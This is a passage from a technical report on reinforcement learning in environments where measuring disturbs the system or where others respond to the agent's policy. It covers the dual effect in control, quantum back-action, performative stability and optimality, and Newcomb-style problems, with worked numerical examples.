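Let *J*(*m*, *P*) be the expected later cost when the controller's estimate of θ has mean *m* and variance *P*. A setting that reduces the variance by η also moves the mean by a random amount, so the expected later cost changes by

Δ = E[ *J*(*m* + √η *w*, *P* − η) ] − *J*(*m*, *P*)

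where *w* is a standard normal variable. On the new definition, there is no dual effect if Δ is zero for every possible η. For sufficiently smooth functions *J*, Wang and colleagues prove that this happens everywhere exactly when

∂*J*/∂*P* = ½ ∂²*J*/∂*m*²

which is the equation that describes how heat spreads along a rod. One of their examples is *J* = *m*² + λ*P*. Learning raises the expected value of *m*² by η and lowers λ*P* by λη, so the two cancel when λ = 1. Information is worth having if λ is above 1 and does harm if it is below 1. The functions that satisfy the equation have a simple interpretation. The controller's expected cost under uncertainty is just the average, over its beliefs about θ, of what it would pay if it knew θ, so knowing θ would save it nothing.

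The new definition also allows for a point beyond which more precision is useless. If later costs depend only on the amount by which the variance exceeds 0.1, a controller whose variance is already 0.08 gains nothing from probing. Its settings still change the variance, so it has a dual effect under the 1974 definition but not under the new one. The result covers only one step of the calculation at a time, so a controller that uses certainty equivalence throughout would need the condition to hold at every step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an effect on later costs may happen to favour the certainty-equivalent setting.

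### When measuring does harm later

In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) rightly model the disturbance caused by measuring as part of the transition probabilities. Their motivating example is an app that asks people how they feel. The answers help it choose when to intervene, but people tire of the questions and start to ignore the app.

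Each step in their model has two halves. The agent first sees the visible part of the state, *Z*, and a noisy sign, *O*, of the hidden part, *U*. It then decides whether to measure, and a measurement reveals *U* exactly. In the second half it chooses its ordinary action. In the diagram of the model, arrows lead to the next state from *Z* and *U*, from the ordinary action and from the measurement, so that

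(*Z*′, *U*′) ~ *T*( · | *Z*, *U*, *I*, *A*)

where *I* is 1 if the agent measured and 0 if not, and *A* is the ordinary action. Measuring has no price of its own, and whatever harm it does shows up in later states.

They then split the advantage of measuring into two parts. Leaving aside a discount factor that multiplies both, it is

E[ *V*₁(*u*) − *V*₀(*u*) ] + ( E[ *V*₀(*u*) ] − *V*₀(*b*) )

*V*₁(*u*) is the value of continuing after a measurement that revealed *u*. *V*₀(*u*) is the value of continuing when *u* is known without a measurement, and *V*₀(*b*) is the value of continuing with only the uncertain belief *b*. The expression in round brackets is the benefit of knowing the state now. It can't be negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. The difference *V*₁ − *V*₀ is the disturbance. In the doctor's case, knowing the infection is worth 0.2. If the test also weakens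 the patient and reduces later value by 0.15, it still has a net benefit of 0.05, but if it reduces later value by 0.3, it does more harm than good.

Knowing the state also speeds up learning. Learning to act well in a POMDP can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Gao and colleagues prove that the option to measure reduces this to polynomial growth, at least when there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the visible part. The agent may have to keep measuring even after it has learned how the environment works, because the hidden state changes at random.

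The algorithm keeps a large set of particles, each a possible history of the hidden state. At every step it draws new values for the unknown parameters of the environment, extends each history by one step, and gives more weight to the histories that fit the latest data. The visible state is also evidence, since a history that makes today's *Z* unlikely was probably wrong about yesterday's *U*. When the agent measures, every particle takes the true value. The algorithm then estimates the value of each choice by linear regression, draws one plausible set of regression coefficients at random, and takes the choice that has the highest estimated value under them. The random draw leads it to try options whose value is still uncertain.

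Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to be more active. Each time step is a day, the hidden state is the user's commitment to being active, the measurement is a survey, and the ordinary action is a notification that suggests a walk. Surveys and notifications both wear down the user's engagement. They simulated 42 users, each based on a real participant's data, and ran every experiment 50 times.

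When surveys did no harm, an agent that sent one every day did best, with the new algorithm close behind. Gao and colleagues also tried two levels of harm. At one, the new algorithm clearly outperformed the alternatives, provided that the user's commitment made enough difference to whether a notification would help. At the other, an agent that never sent surveys did best overall, although the new algorithm was earning reward faster by the later stages. The paper's text and its description of the results are inconsistent about which level was more harmful. Never sending surveys worked much less well when the app's passive record of physical activity no longer provided information about the user's commitment. An earlier algorithm from Krale and colleagues, designed for settings where each measurement reduces reward by a fixed amount, generally did worse than the new one, partly because it had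 to sort continuous quantities into a few discrete levels.

### A thermometer at 20 °C and at 10 millikelvin

Measurement can disturb a purely physical system. In a resistance thermometer, the current used to take the reading also heats the sensor. At room temperature, a milliwatt of measuring power warms a poorly mounted industrial sensor by a quarter of a degree, according to Otomański and colleagues. An engineer can measure this error and remove it by taking readings at two currents. The heating grows with the square of the current, so a current √2 times as large doubles it. If the sensor reads 20.25 °C at 1 milliampere and 20.50 °C at 1.41 milliamperes, the reading at zero current would have been 20.00 °C.

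Near absolute zero the same procedure needs far smaller currents, because heat leaves the sensor much more slowly. In a metal film at these temperatures, the current heats the electrons, and they pass the heat on to the surrounding atoms at a rate of

power = Σ*V* (*T*_e⁵ − *T*₀⁵)

where *V* is the film's volume, *T*_e the temperature of the electrons, *T*₀ that of the atoms, and Σ a constant of about 2 × 10⁹ W m⁻³ K⁻⁵ for many metals. The thermometer's resistance reflects *T*_e, but the experimenter wants *T*₀.

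In a refrigerator at 10 millikelvin, a film sensor one millimetre square and one micrometre thick reads 14 millikelvin when measured with a picowatt of power. The same power would change a room-temperature reading by less than a billionth of a degree. To keep the error to 1%, the power must stay below about 10 femtowatts (10⁻¹⁴ W), which limits the current in a 1,000-ohm sensor to about 3 nanoamperes. By the formula, a milliwatt would heat the electrons to nearly 0.9 kelvin, and in practice it would also overwhelm the refrigerator. The effect of a disturbance depends on the size of what it disturbs, as with the picojoule that has no noticeable effect on a room but destroys a cloud of cold atoms.

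How to model self-heating depends on whether the agent controls the current. If the current is always on, the sensor settles at a constant offset, which the modeller can include in *O*. If the agent decides when to measure, the sensor's temperature depends on how recently the agent took a measurement. The modeller then has to add that temperature to the state and let each measurement change it through *P*.

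### Quantum back-action

An experimenter can reduce a thermometer's self-heating as far as noise and the time available for measurement allow. In quantum mechanics, however, a measurement that yields information about an unknown state generally has to disturb that state. Physicists call this disturbance back-action.

The simplest case is a qubit, a system with two basic states, 0 and 1, which can also be in a superposition of both. A projective measurement returns 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on the superposition, and leaves the qubit in whichever state it returned. Measuring again gives the same result, so an experimenter can't learn the original superposition from one qubit and has to prepare many in the same way and measure each. Bukov and Marquardt note that the resources needed to find the complete state grow exponentially with the number of particles. In their framework,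 the RL state can be this quantum state, which the agent never sees directly.

Measuring a qubit can change the qubit as well as what the observer knows. Someone who lifts a cup and finds a coin showing heads also goes from uncertainty to certainty, but the coin doesn't change. A later test can show the change in the qubit. A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns an equal superposition into the state 0 with certainty. If someone measures the qubit before the operation, the final result is 0 only half the time, even if nobody looks at the first result. Measuring has changed the probability of a later event from 1 to 0.5, which is influence in the sense this report uses for actions.

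A weaker measurement can cause a smaller disturbance. *Experiment-compatible measurement-feedback quantum state preparation with reinforcement learning* (Nie, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a common description in which a weak measurement returns the quantity's average value plus noise with variance 1/(8*gt*), where *g* is the measurement's strength and *t* its duration. The table applies this formula to a qubit whose two states have the values +1 and −1. It gives the chance of telling the two states apart from one reading, and the chance that a superposition still ends up as 0 after the Hadamard gate if nobody uses the reading.

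| Strength × duration | Correct identification of 0 or 1 | Superposition still gives 0 later |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 84% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 51% |

A strong measurement almost always identifies the state but destroys nearly all of the superposition. A very weak measurement does little damage and reveals little. Repeating it builds up both the information and the damage, so an experimenter can't avoid the trade-off by taking many weak measurements. But an experimenter who records the results can calculate how each measurement altered the state, then use that to correct or steer it.

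A non-demolition measurement preserves the quantity it measures but can disturb the rest of the state. *Preparation of cavity Fock state superpositions by reinforcement learning exploiting measurement back-action* (Perret and Bérubé-Lauzière, 2023) describes one that counts the photons in a microwave cavity without absorbing any. A qubit interacts briefly with the cavity, and each photon shifts the qubit's phase by a fixed angle. The experimenter then measures the qubit, which gives a little information about the number of photons. If the cavity already holds a definite number, the measurement leaves it unchanged, and repeated measurements gradually reveal the number. But the measurement generally changes a superposition of different numbers, because each result makes some numbers more likely and others less likely.

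### The observer effect and the uncertainty principle

People often explain Heisenberg's uncertainty principle by saying that measuring a particle's position knocks it and changes its momentum. Heisenberg's own thought experiment of 1927, in which a microscope locates an electron by bouncing light off it, encouraged this reading. The knock is an example of the observer effect, a change that the act of measuring causes, and a warm thermometer is another. The usual form of the uncertainty principle concerns something else:

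Δ*x* × Δ*p* ≥ ℏ/2

Here Δ*x* and Δ*p* are the spreads in position and momentum, and ℏ is the reduced Planck constant. To test the inequality, an experimenter prepares many particles in the same state, measures the position of half and the momentum of the other half, and checks the two spreads against the inequality. No particle undergoes both measurements, so no position measurement could have disturbed a momentum result. The inequality limits which states can exist, and it would still hold if every instrument disturbed the particles as little as quantum mechanics allows.

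Bukov and Marquardt list randomness and the effect of measurement as separate differences between quantum and classical systems. The uncertainty principle makes measurement results random, and measurement is an action because it collapses the state. Collecting more data reduces the error in an average but does not reduce the spread of individual results.

The uncertainty principle has no practical effect on an agent in an ordinary room. If an electron's position has a spread of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its velocity must have a spread of at least 580 kilometres a second, but for a one-gram relay contact located to within a micrometre, the minimum spread is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ metres a second. The thermometer's self-heating affects the heater controller many orders of magnitude more than the uncertainty principle or quantum back-action does.

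### Controllers that use the disturbance

Back-action changes a quantum state, so a controller can use it to produce a target state. Serge Haroche's group did this in experiments that prepared definite numbers of photons in a cavity. The photon-counting measurement leaves such states unchanged, so repeated measurement, together with small corrections from a microwave drive, moved the cavity towards the target number, where it stayed.

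Perret and Bérubé-Lauzière used reinforcement learning for the harder task of preparing a superposition of two photon numbers. The measurement leaves this target state unchanged only if it can't distinguish the two numbers. For 1 and 6 photons, they set the phase shift per photon to 4π/5, so that five extra photons shift the qubit's phase by exactly two full turns. But the measurement then also can't distinguish 1 and 6 photons from 11, 16 and so on, or from any superposition of these numbers. It can bring the cavity into this family of states but can't select the target state.

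A conventional controller, designed to get closer to the target at every step, failed at this. The learned controller could make large early moves that temporarily took the cavity further away. In simulations, it prepared superpositions with a fidelity above 98%, where 100% is a perfect match, using only its choice of drive pulses and the back-action. Its fidelity was lower when the simulation included losses to the cavity's surroundings, but it could recover when a photon escaped. A newer learning algorithm, truncated quantile critic, outperformed the more widely used proximal policy optimization.

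The controller that Nie and colleagues published in June 2026 chooses which correction to apply at each step and also what to measure next. It is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, and it receives only the noisy measurement results. Some earlier learned controllers relied during training on the complete quantum state, which is available only in simulation.

The reward posed the same problem. Nie and colleagues wanted to bring a system into its lowest-energy state, but the energy is a sum of terms that can't be measured together. For atoms in a lattice, measuring the energy of hopping between sites requires releasing the atoms and imaging them in flight, while measuring their interaction energy requires imaging them in place. The program therefore measures one term at random at the end of each run and divides the result by the probability of choosing that term.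 If the two terms average −3 and 1, a coin toss between them gives rewards based on −6 or 2, which average to the correct total of −2. To reduce the noise in this reward, they subtract each term's value in the target state. This requires some knowledge of that state, though a rough guess would still work, with more noise.

In simulations of non-interacting atoms in a four-site lattice, the system converged by the time the measurement strength multiplied by the elapsed time reached 1.2, while a 2023 protocol needed more than 3. With strong interactions, the learned controller reached clearly lower energies than protocols with fixed feedback rules. It also brought four qubits close to a GHZ state, a superposition of "all up" and "all down", using corrections that rotated each qubit separately. Such rotations can't create entanglement, the quantum correlation that makes a GHZ state useful, so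 the entanglement came from the back-action of measuring the qubits collectively.

Systems of four sites or four qubits are small enough to simulate exactly, so these tests don't show how the method scales. Nie and colleagues have not yet run it on a physical device. However, Bukov and Marquardt cite a 2023 experiment that used learned feedback on real hardware. A neural network on a specialised chip controlled a superconducting qubit in real time, with a delay of less than a microsecond.

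## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Human drivers cut in front of self-driving cars because they expect such cars to brake. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) cites reports of this bullying from real roads. The drivers respond to what they know about the cars' policy, meaning how the cars generally behave, rather than to any single action. An environment that responds to the agent's policy in this way is policy-dependent.

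Bell and colleagues describe an experiment that would miss the effect of a car's policy on other drivers. Every day a car picks careful or aggressive driving at random, and other drivers can't tell which it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful driving does better, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. The maker then sells thousands of careful cars. Other drivers learn to expect careful driving from them, journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Random choice is the right way to measure the effect of a single action, but here it measures that effect under a policy of choosing at random, while the maker deploys a policy of always driving carefully.

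Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast published with authority changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the resulting outcome is a continuous function of it, also between 0 and 1, then the function's graph must meet the diagonal at some fixed point, where the outcome equals the forecast. The survey calls a prediction's influence on its own target "performativity", and reinforcement learning researchers have adopted both the term and the search for fixed points.

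### A decision process with the policy as an input

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy-dependent decision process as a separate MDP for every policy π:

*M*(π) = ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*_π, *R*_π, γ⟩

The states and actions stay the same, but the transition probabilities and rewards may change with the agent's policy π. A value therefore depends on two policies, and *V*(π′; π) is the value of following π′ in the environment that has adapted to π.

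In an ordinary MDP, a new policy changes which states the agent visits and therefore what data it collects. In a policy-dependent environment, a new policy also changes the process that generates the data, as Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) point out in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. The same action in the same state then has different results under different policies.

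Suppose a self-driving car comes to a busy junction once a day. It can cross carefully, giving way whenever in doubt (option A), or take a longer road round the junction (option B). The longer road is always worth 0.5. A careful crossing is worth 1 − 0.8*p*, where *p* is the share of days on which the policy picks A, because drivers who expect the car to give way cut in more. The value of the policy is

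*p*(1 − 0.8*p*) + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − 0.8*p*²

| Share of careful crossings, *p* | Worth of A | Worth of B | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.3125 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.578 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.200 |

In a short trial before deployment, A looks worth 1.0, twice as much as B, but a car that then chooses A every day gets 0.2. The trial measured A correctly for drivers who had not yet learned what to expect from the car.

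A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy does better in the environment that has adapted to π, which means that π maximises *V*(π′; π) over all π′. In the example, the car's policy is stable only at *p* = 0.625. Both options are then worth 0.5, so no other share would do better against drivers who expect this one. Below 0.625, A does better than B in the car's records, and above it B does better.

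A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises *V*(π; π), its value once the environment has adapted to it. Here that is *p* = 0.3125. At this share a careful crossing is worth 0.75 and the longer road 0.5, so the car's own records, which don't show how the environment would respond, suggest crossing more often. Raising the share by a small amount δ gains 0.25δ from the extra crossings, but it also lowers the value of every crossing by 0.8δ. On the 31% of days when the car already crosses, this loses 0.25δ, which cancels the gain.

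The stable policy has exactly the same value as never using the junction. In Mandal and colleagues' one-state example, the gap between a stable policy and a better one has the same cause but is smaller, at most about 0.03 per step on a reward of 0.5.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that stability is easy to check. The designer collects data under the current policy, retrains, and sees whether the new policy would do better on those data. Optimality can't be checked this way, because data from one policy don't in general show how people would respond to a different policy. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. They also separate two ways to improve: learning, which means doing better in present conditions, and steering, which means moving conditions somewhere more favourable. When drivers expect a share of 0.625, every policy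 is worth 0.5, so learning can't improve the result and the remaining 0.078 has to come from steering.

### What retraining finds

Engineers usually deal with a changed environment by retraining on fresh data, but at the junction this makes results worse. After the trial, the program always crosses. Retraining on the new data lowers its estimate of A to 0.2, so it switches to the longer road every day. Once drivers have forgotten their old expectation, A looks worth 1.0 again, so the program goes back to crossing. It keeps alternating between policies worth 0.2 and 0.5, and averages 0.35 if it spends equal time on each.

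Perdomo and colleagues, who founded the field with *Performative Prediction* (2020), found conditions under which retraining a predictive model converges to a stable model. The main condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. They observed that reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of the same problem. But when both transitions and rewards respond to the agent's policy, each round of retraining also changes which patterns of behaviour are possible, so Mandal and colleagues needed a new proof.

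They describe a policy by its occupancy *d*, the discounted amount of time it spends on each pair of state and action. Their sensitivity condition limits how fast the environment can change with it:

‖*R*_*d* − *R*_*d*′‖ ≤ ε_*R* ‖*d* − *d*′‖ and ‖*P*_*d* − *P*_*d*′‖ ≤ ε_*P* ‖*d* − *d*′‖

Under this condition a stable policy always exists. To make retraining reach one, they subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖*d*‖² from the objective, which discourages extreme policies. Retraining then converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

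λ > 12|*S*|^(3/2) × (2ε_*R* + 5|*S*|ε_*P*) / (1 − γ)⁴

where |*S*| is the number of states. At the junction, with γ = 0, the penalty turns each round of retraining into

*p*_next = 0.5 + (0.5 − 0.8*p*)/(2λ)

With λ = 1, the share goes from 0 to 0.75, 0.45, 0.57 and 0.52, and settles at about 0.54. Any λ above 0.4 stops the endless alternation. The theorem requires 13.6, and a penalty that strong holds the share at 0.504, a nearly even split regardless of what the options are worth. For the same sensitivities, raising γ to 0.95 multiplies the required λ by 160,000. The theorem shows that retraining can settle, but at the λ it requires, the penalty far outweighs the reward.

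Pollatos and colleagues let an adversary corrupt a fraction ε of the training data, and prove that a robust version of retraining still comes close to a stable policy, with an error proportional to √ε. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends this notion of stability to several learners at once, and shows that a stable equilibrium exists under a similar sensitivity condition.

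All of this work looks for stable policies, but a designer wants the optimal one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents what it describes as the first algorithm that finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm compares slightly different policies, each after the environment has adapted to it, to estimate how the value changes with the policy. At the junction, a crossing share *p* of 0.615 is worth 0.505 and a share of 0.635 is worth 0.495, so the value falls by 0.5 per unit of *p* and the car should cross less often. Data collected under the stable policy alone would not show this.

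The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly, that the agent visit every state often enough, and that the bonus for randomness be strong relative to the environment's response. The resulting policy is therefore optimal for the reward plus that bonus. Comparing policies may also be slow in practice, since drivers need time to get used to each policy before its measured value is meaningful.

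The sensitivity condition is hard to verify, and it fails if others change their behaviour abruptly. Suppose drivers ignore the car's habits until it crosses carefully on more than half of all days, and then cut in constantly. Crossing carefully (A) is worth 1 when its frequency *p* is at most 0.5, and 0.2 when *p* is higher. No single policy is stable, because the best response to the data is to cross carefully every day if *p* is at most 0.5, and never if it is higher.

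*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies agents that draw a policy at random at the start of each episode, while the environment responds to the policy drawn. If episodes last long enough for drivers to notice a change, and the car uses a share of 0.5 in 37.5% of episodes and 0.51 in the others, a careful crossing is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the longer road. Against these drivers, any fixed alternative would get 0.5 and the mixture gets 0.498, so the mixture is stable to within 0.002. However, keeping to a share of 0.5 in every episode would be worth 0.75. Dropping the sensitivity condition makes a stable solution easier to find but does not improve it.

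Farina and Perdomo had already shown in 2026 that such mixtures always achieve stability in prediction tasks, however erratic the response. Mandal proves that in reinforcement learning this holds only for a weaker, local kind of stability, which compares alternatives in the states that the deployed policies visit. His algorithm gradually shifts probability towards better actions in each state. After *T* rounds, the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/√*T*, whatever the environment's response.

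Testing for global stability means evaluating each alternative policy on the states it would itself reach. Mandal's counterexample is a chain of states that can end in a permanent reward of 1 or a permanent reward of 0. A mixture of policies can be perfectly stable locally in this chain, but every mixture leaves a global gap that doesn't shrink. To get near global stability, he has to assume a limit, ε_*P*, on how much the transitions can vary between policies, though the rewards may still change abruptly. The remaining gap is then at most of the order of γε_*P*/(1 − γ)³, and he proves that no algorithm learning from sampled experience can beat the order of γε_*P*/(1 − γ). These two expressions differ by a factor of 400 at γ = 0.95, so how much instability a designer must accept is still largely open.

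### How much others respond

A single careful car in a city of a million drivers has no reputation to exploit. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can change the people who use its system:

*P* = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[ dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*)) ]

Here *u* is a participant, *z*(*u*) is that person's current data, *z*_*f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and "dist" is a chosen measure of distance. For a video platform, *z* could be the hours a viewer spends on a certain kind of video, and *f* could be a new recommendation algorithm.

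A firm with low performative power can train on the data it has and ignore the fact that people will respond. Hardt and colleagues prove that

loss after training on existing data ≤ lowest possible loss + 4*LP*

where *L* is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance in the data. Two policies can each move people by up to *P* from where they are now, and so by up to 2*P* from each other. This error enters twice, once in judging the policy the firm picks and once in judging the best one, which gives the factor of 4. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a small seller in a competitive market, who takes the price as given.

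Suppose the drivers at the junction respond much more weakly, so that a careful crossing is worth 1 − 0.01*p*. No policy can then change its worth by more than 0.01. With *L* = 1, ignoring the drivers' response loses at most 0.04. The actual loss is zero, because always crossing is worth 0.99 and no policy is worth more. The loss stays zero up to a response of 0.25*p*, where the bound is 1. Low power is therefore a good reason to ignore a response, though ignoring it may lose little even when power is high.

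The permission applies only to the variables in *z*. A platform might have little power over how long people watch but a great deal over what video makers produce, and Hardt and colleagues treat these as separate quantities with separate participants. The permission also applies to only one firm at a time. If customers spread evenly over *C* firms, each firm has 1/*C* of a monopoly's power. Suppose ten car makers share the traffic equally, drivers expect the average of their policies, and each maker chooses the best share for itself given what the others do. They all settle on a share of about 0.57 and get 0.526, whereas a single maker would choose 0.3125 and get 0.578. As the number of firms grows, the outcome approaches the monopoly's stable policy. Each maker is right that its own policy has little effect, but together they lose most of the possible gain.

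Researchers can measure a firm's performative power without a model of the market. The definition takes the largest effect over all the firm's possible actions, so the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues propose measuring the effect of changing the order in which a platform displays items. Suppose swapping the top two results lowers the share of people who click on the former top result from 30% to 20%. The platform's power over clicks is then at least 0.1, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks. Such estimates are also available from existing studies, such as Narayanan and Kalyanam's 2015 work on the position of search advertisements.

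A firm that wants to ignore how users respond to its policy needs an upper bound on its power, because a lower bound can only show that it has some. Hardt and colleagues derive an upper bound in a theoretical model where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. The bound holds because no user will put more into adapting than the service is worth to them beyond their next best option. A firm whose users lose nothing by leaving therefore has no power over them.

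### When others predict the agent

Some environments respond to what the agent will do before it acts. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

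Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which the transitions and rewards take the policy as an input. This is the same kind of object as *M*(π), reached from decision theory, and nothing in it requires the other parties to respond rationally. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes only the closed box with probability *q* gets 10*q* on average when it does so, and 5 + 10*q* when it takes both. Taking both always pays 5 more. But the value of the whole policy is

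*q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*)(5 + 10*q*) = 5 + 5*q*

which is highest for an agent that never takes both.

Many reinforcement learning programs are value-based. They estimate how much each action is worth in each state and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program converges to a policy, with estimates that are accurate for that policy, then the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. If another action were better, it would eventually have the highest estimate and the program would shift toward it. In a problem with a single state, such as these, a ratifiable policy is the same as a performatively stable one. A value-based program that converges in Newcomb's problem therefore takes both boxes for 5 instead of one for 10, and at the junction it can settle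 only on the share worth 0.5.

The agent may never settle on a policy. In another old problem, Death has gone to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A common learning rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random exploration. It can't hold an even split between the cities, or a share of 0.625 at the junction, so it never converges in either problem. Softmax, which makes actions with higher estimated values more probable, can hold such shares, but Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where it moves away from the only ratifiable policy. Some value-based learners do find the optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, which is to choose at random. Bell and colleagues also expect most real problems to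 be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what a car meets on the road responds only to its actions.

An agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations can treat its choice as evidence about what agents that reason the same way will do. Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If an agent treats its choice as independent of its copy's choice, it will defect. The agents described in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* expect their copies to act as they do, so they cooperate. This is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcomes the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. *Embedded Universal Predictive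 Intelligence* proves that such agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium if the possibilities they consider include the true universe with themselves in it.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent on a different principle. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent hold a set of hypotheses without giving each a probability, and it judges a policy by its result under the worst of them. In their version of Newcomb's problem the transparent box holds $1 and the closed box $10 or nothing. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy, and predicts that the agent will take one box with probability *q*(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward works out at

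11 − 10α + *q*(20α − 11)

so taking one box is best if α is above 0.55, and the agent duly switched there.

The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no rival hypotheses to be pessimistic about. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, and any program that did so with the same information would have found the same answer. Aryal and colleagues also reject evidential decision theory, which they say makes the right choice in Newcomb's problem for the wrong reason and can choose wrongly in similar cases. The two proposals therefore both recommend taking one box, but for different reasons.

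Worst-case reasoning does make a difference when nobody knows how strongly others will respond. Suppose the car's designer knows only that a careful crossing is worth 1 − *kp*, with *k* somewhere between 0 and 0.8. The worst case is always *k* = 0.8, so the cautious policy is to cross 31.25% of the time, which guarantees 0.578. If drivers turn out not to respond at all, this policy gets 0.656, whereas always crossing would have got 1. Aryal and colleagues found that worst-case reasoning could help or hurt in a test where the more rewarding of two options sometimes hid a catastrophic trap. When traps were common but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed them rare, its median regret was about 610, against 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When traps were rare, median regret was 0.4 for the Bayesian agent and 40 for the infra-Bayesian one. All these tests had a single state, and the method has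 not yet been scaled up to larger problems.

### Putting other people's expectations into the state

Much of this could be the result of a badly chosen state. If the drivers' expectations affect what happens at the junction and depend on what the agent has actually done, the modeller should have included them in the state. For example, let *e* be the share of careful crossings that drivers expect. It moves a small fraction of the way towards 1 after each crossing and towards 0 after each day on the longer road. A careful crossing is worth 1 − 0.8*e*. The next *e* depends only on the present *e* and the action, so this is an ordinary MDP with *e* in the state.

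In this MDP, stable and optimal policies differ in how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that maximizes only today's reward crosses whenever *e* is below 0.625, which keeps expectations near that level and earns about 0.5 a day. An agent that gives the distant future almost full weight crosses on about 31% of days and earns 0.578 a day. If the agent's horizon is about as long as drivers take to adapt, the best share of days to cross is about 42%.

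The agent needs to observe *e*, or infer it from how drivers behave, and it needs experience of more than one level of *e*. A trial that ends before anyone has formed an expectation provides neither. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models such slow adjustment by letting the current environment depend on its own previous dynamics as well as on the deployed policy.

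Some versions of Newcomb's problem don't require a larger state. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP is enough if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. With Aryal and colleagues' payoffs and an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. An ordinary learner would discover that one box is better by trying each option.

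The objection fails when others respond to something that no past action has revealed, as the electricity supplier does when it reads the heater controller's program. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) studies environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. A supplier could run a copy of the controller, find that it would keep heating at ten times the normal price, and charge more for that reason. Adding the records of the controller's past behavior to the state would not explain the higher price, because they cover only the prices it actually faced.

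One could restore an ordinary decision problem by putting the entire program into the state and treating the choice of program as the first action. But the designer would then have to choose among a large number of policies. Even with two actions and 20 states, there are more than a million deterministic policies, and the designer can learn each one's value only by deploying it or by knowing how others would respond. If the controller also learns while it runs, its program keeps changing, and a supplier who reads the program may change the price each time.

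## When an effect is large enough to change a decision

A designer who has to decide what to put in a model can ask what it would cost to leave an effect out. To find out, take the model that omits the effect and work out the best policy in that model. Then run this policy in the true environment and compare it with the best policy there. The value lost is the regret:

regret = *V*(π\*) − *V*(π̂)

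Here *V* is value in the true environment, π̂ is the policy that looked best in the model, and π\* is the policy that is actually best. The effect matters to the decision if the regret exceeds a tolerance the designer has chosen. Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this regret the performance loss and averages it over starting states, using weights the user chooses.

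If the heater controller's model leaves out the thermometer's self-heating, the controller will treat a reading of 20 °C as the room's actual temperature and keep the room at about 19.75 °C. If the reward each minute is minus the distance from 20 °C, the controller will receive about −0.25 per minute instead of 0. A family that tolerates half a degree can ignore the error, but a laboratory that tolerates only a tenth of a degree can't.

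The test also works when others respond to the policy, if the policy runs long enough for them to adapt. At the junction where drivers cut in on careful cars, a car whose model omits this response crosses every day, which is worth 0.378 a day less than the best policy.

The comparison should use the best policy that the agent could follow with its own sensors. Otherwise the regret also includes the reward lost by not having better sensors, and whether to improve the sensors is a separate decision.

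### A limit that needs only the size of the error

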